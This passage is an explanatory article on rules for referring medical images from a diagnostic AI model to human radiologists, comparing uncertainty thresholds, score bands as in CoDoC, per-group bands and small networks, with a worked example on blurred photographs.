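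Dvijotham and Cemgil described the work in July 2023 as purely theoretical. It used historical records, and nobody had tried the system in a clinic, though they said they were working with outside partners to evaluate it. The team published its code and said it would release the scores, opinions and diagnoses behind its results, so other researchers can repeat the calculations and add the missing comparison with a plain uncertainty threshold. But researchers can't use those records to learn how radiologists would behave if they received only the referred cases.

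### Between one threshold and a trained network

A hospital can choose from several referral rules that are more complex than a single threshold but simpler than a large network. Each step up in complexity lets the rule use another kind of difference between readers and the model.

| Rule | Numbers to fit | Difference it can use |
|---|---|---|
| One uncertainty threshold | 1 | How unsure the model is |
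| A band of scores set from readers' answers, as in CoDoC | 2, after smoothing | Where on the scale readers beat the model |
| A separate band for each named group | 2 per group | Groups that staff can describe, such as blurred images |
| A small network on the model's outputs | About 2,000 to 66,000 | Which answer the model gave, as well as its confidence |
| A network that reads the image | As many as a diagnostic model may have | Patterns that nobody has named |

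The rule in the third row may give many hospitals the most benefit for its added complexity. Suppose a clinic uses a threshold to refer 300 of every 1,000 photographs. Of these, 200 are clear, with a mean reader advantage of 0.20, and 100 are blurred, with a mean advantage of −0.05, because the reader is slightly worse than the model on them. The referrals add 40 − 5 = 35 correct answers. If the clinic stops referring blurred photographs and refers the 100 next most uncertain clear ones instead, with a mean advantage of 0.10, the referrals add 40 + 10 = 50. This one extra condition therefore adds 15 correct answers per 1,000 photographs, or 1.5 percentage points, the same gain as in the first example of this section.

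An auditor or a new radiologist can read that condition. It explicitly assumes that readers are worse than the model on blurred photographs. When a new reader arrives, the clinic can test this assumption by asking them to read a sample of blurred photographs with known diagnoses. With a trained network, the clinic would have to retest the whole rule, because nobody knows which of the reader's weaknesses the network relies on.

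The British CoDoC results suggest that a separate referral band for women over 70 might help. The model had much lower specificity than the radiologists for these women. CoDoC didn't use age, but it referred more of them because their scores fell in its band more often. This recovered much of the lost specificity, although the radiologists alone still did better. A separate band could send more of these women to a radiologist without changing referrals for younger women. But setting the cut-offs would require enough cancers in each age group, which is far more feasible with 1,198 cancers than with 26.

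A small network is worth having when a model has many possible answers and the reader is better at some of them than others, as with the dog and melanoma specialists. With only two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer, referring cases within a band of scores can work almost as well. A network that reads the image is the only option in the table that could have helped with tuberculosis products 4 and 5, unless staff could identify a group of patients on whom radiologists beat the model.
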